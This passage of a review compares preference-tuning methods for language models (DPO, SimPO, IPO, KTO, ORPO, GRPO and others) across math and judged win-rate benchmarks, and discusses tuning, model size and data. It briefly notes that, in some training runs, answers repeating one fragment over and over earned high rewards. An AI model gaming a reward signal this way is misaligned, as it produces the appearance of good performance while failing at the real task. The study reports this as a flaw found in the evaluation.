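| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict scoring, SimPO moves from last to first at 7B, and Li attributes the reversal to model size. The result is fragile. Under flexible scoring, DPO leads at 7B and SimPO is fourth of five. SimPO's lead over DPO under strict scoring is 2.0 points, or 26 problems, and the 7B runs were done before the random seeds were fixed, so each method has effectively one run. When Li repeated DPO on a 3B model with working seeds, the two runs differed by four points.

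The reversal also doesn't appear in the tuned mathematics experiment of Gorbatovski and colleagues. On GSM8K, SimPO scored 78.9% to DPO's 83.0% at 7B, and 85.9% to DPO's 87.3% at 14B. They used different training problems and started from models without chat training, so this isn't an exact replication, but it makes it unlikely that SimPO generally wins at larger sizes.

Li's 3B results show how much a scoring rule can matter even without a judge. Supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score from 10.7% to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score from 62.9% to 44.3%. Before fine-tuning, the model solved many problems but put the answers in the wrong format. Fine-tuning taught it some of the format, but it then gave far fewer correct answers.

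These results all come from one family of models trained on one kind of mathematics problem, so Li's ranking can't show which method works best for open-ended requests. Li acknowledges that instruction following remains untested.

### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest search, reported in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, with more than 3,500 training runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their main count is 17 algorithms, although the results table has 18 rows. Most of the algorithms use reinforcement learning or sampling, and SimPO, ORPO and CPO are not included. Their version of DPO collects new preferences during training, unlike the version in most reviews.

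For each algorithm they tried three values for each of three settings, then compared the selected model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model rated the answers, so these win rates involve no prompted judge but still depend on how a model scores answers. GRPO, in the table below, generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. REINFORCE is a much older and simpler algorithm of the same general type.

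| Algorithm | Win rate on summaries (%) | Win rate on dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO, with new preferences | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline reward | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

With 200 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the first four algorithms are nearly tied on summaries. IPO equals DPO on summaries but trails it by 18 points on dialogue, so a review that quoted only one task would give the wrong impression of IPO.

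Spangher and colleagues put the rater's accuracy at about 70%. The rater also belongs to the same Gemma family as the reward model used in training, so the two may share biases that people don't have. In some runs, answers that repeated the same fragment over and over received high rewards. The best runs tended to use the smallest learning rates in the search, so even smaller rates might have changed the ranking of the methods.

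### Loss, tuning, size and data

Reruns scored by a language-model judge and reruns scored without one agree most closely about DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that, with tuning, IPO and the modified ORPO scored within about 1.5 points of DPO on both LC win rate and mathematics. Spangher and colleagues put their version of DPO near the top on both tasks. Li's results are consistent with a few variants doing somewhat better than DPO on GSM8K, but not with any doing much better.

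The reruns give different results for SimPO. It clearly beats DPO on length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but on mathematics it is the weakest of the four tuned pairwise methods at both model sizes. Li's low score for SimPO at 1.5B parameters adds little evidence, given the settings used.

The fine-tuning term also has opposite effects on judge scores and mathematics. Adding it lowered LC win rate by 4.4 points in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and removing it helped ORPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' judged experiments. On GSM8K, however, Li's best variant was ORPO with the term included. In the 2024 SimPO comparison, methods with the term kept more of the Llama models' mathematical ability but scored low with the judge. Whether a developer should include the term probably depends on what the model is for.

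The next table sets the effect of the loss beside that of other choices. The LC figures use GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, and all effects are in points:

| What changed | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, among four tuned pairwise methods | LC, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 |
| Loss, among all eight tuned methods | LC, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4 |
| Tuning $\beta$ for ASFT | LC, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3 |
| Separate SFT stage for ORPO | LC, Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 |
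| Retuning and two more epochs for DPO | LC, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.7 |
| Llama 3B to 8B, with DPO | LC | 15.4 |
| Loss, among four preference methods | GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 5.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B to 7B, with DPO | GSM8K | 34.8 |

Model size has by far the largest effect, though a developer with a fixed budget for running the model may be unable to use a larger one. Tuning and the order of training stages usually matter more than the choice among the popular pairwise losses. A comparison can exaggerate the importance of tuning by including a terrible setting. The 5.7-point gain from tuning DPO is the most persuasive figure because it started from an ordinary run that another paper might well have published as its baseline.

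There is less evidence about data. Zhao and colleagues tested one other way of forming the preference pairs, a type of rejection sampling that tends to keep a model's higher-scoring answers and then pairs the best and worst of these. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it raised DPO's LC win rate by about one point but lowered that of DPO with length normalization by about the same amount. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning data and found that 10% of UltraChat was enough to reach at least 95% of the final LC win rate. The source of the answers in the preference pairs seems to matter more, since changing it shifted DPO's LC win rate by six or seven points in experiments by Sun and colleagues.

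The training data also determine where the choice of loss matters. Five of Li's 1.5B models, trained on GSM8K problems with different methods, differ by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by no more than 0.5 points on the harder MATH problems.
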